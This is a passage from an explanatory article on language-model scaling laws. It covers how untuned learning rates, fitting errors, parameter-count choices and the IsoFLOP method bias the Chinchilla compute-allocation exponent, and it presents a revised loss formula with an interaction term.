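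Choosing the learning rate separately for each model, instead of fixing it at 0.001, lowered the exponent by 0.09. Because 0.001 was the lowest of the four candidates, it was too low for any model that trained best at a different rate. Training several cosine runs of matched length, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, raised the exponent slightly compared with a single cosine run, whereas under the schedule explanation it should have fallen.

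These models are very small, with a context of only 16 tokens, and the candidate learning rates were up to five times apart. An exponent fitted to only five models is also sensitive to small changes in the data. The experiment supports the view that an untuned learning rate can bias the exponent and that decay matters less, but the size of the effect could be quite different in larger models.

### How firm the newer exponent is

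Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods did not agree exactly on an exponent of 0.5. Fitting the loss formula gave 0.46, which was lower than the other two estimates and had an implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. They refitted the formula and got 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. Their fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

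The mistake came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The paper added to the mistake by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Correcting the fit changed the exponent by 0.06, about twice as much as learning-rate decay did in the experiments of Porian and colleagues.

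Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that using any of three plausible counts made no meaningful difference to the law. When they deliberately distorted the counts, multiplying them all by the same number left α nearly unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant moved it between 0.20 and 0.48. With β at 0.366, the allocation exponent then ranges from about 0.65 to 0.43. Subtracting parameters raises the exponent, as in the 2020 study.

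The IsoFLOP method can also give biased results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a parabola fitted to an IsoFLOP curve has its minimum in the wrong place when α and β differ, even with noise-free data. If the model sizes are centred on the true optimum at every budget, the error is a constant factor and the exponent is still correct, but real experiments generally don't meet this condition. On the Chinchilla data, the parabola method gave an allocation that would waste 37.9% of the compute at Chinchilla's scale, judged against the fitted loss formula. Removing the points most likely to cause bias reduced this to 12.5%. Porian and colleagues interpolated between their measured losses instead of fitting parabolas, so this bias should not affect their result.

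Fitting the whole loss formula has a different weakness, which is that sets of constants that fit the data similarly well can extrapolate very differently. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published datasets, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. For each, they searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as those from the usual procedure, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better fitting would narrow these ranges, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75. These disagreements are about loss, and the allocation exponent may be better determined.

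The formula itself may be wrong, too. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trained 134 combinations of model size and training length, with the learning rate and batch size for each taken from the Step Law. This comes close to satisfying the rule that every point should be tuned. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues still made systematic errors where models were very large or very small for the amount of text. A version that lets model size and data interact did better:

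L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The original formula is the special case k = 1. On three larger runs outside the range of the fit, the new formula had an average error of 0.70%, compared with 5.17% for the original. On another research group's largest runs, the new formula was only slightly better, at 2.31% compared with 2.46%. The recommended ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas diverge as compute grows, and differ about 100-fold at the scale of the largest current models. Videau and colleagues report that the new formula matches the measured ratios more closely.
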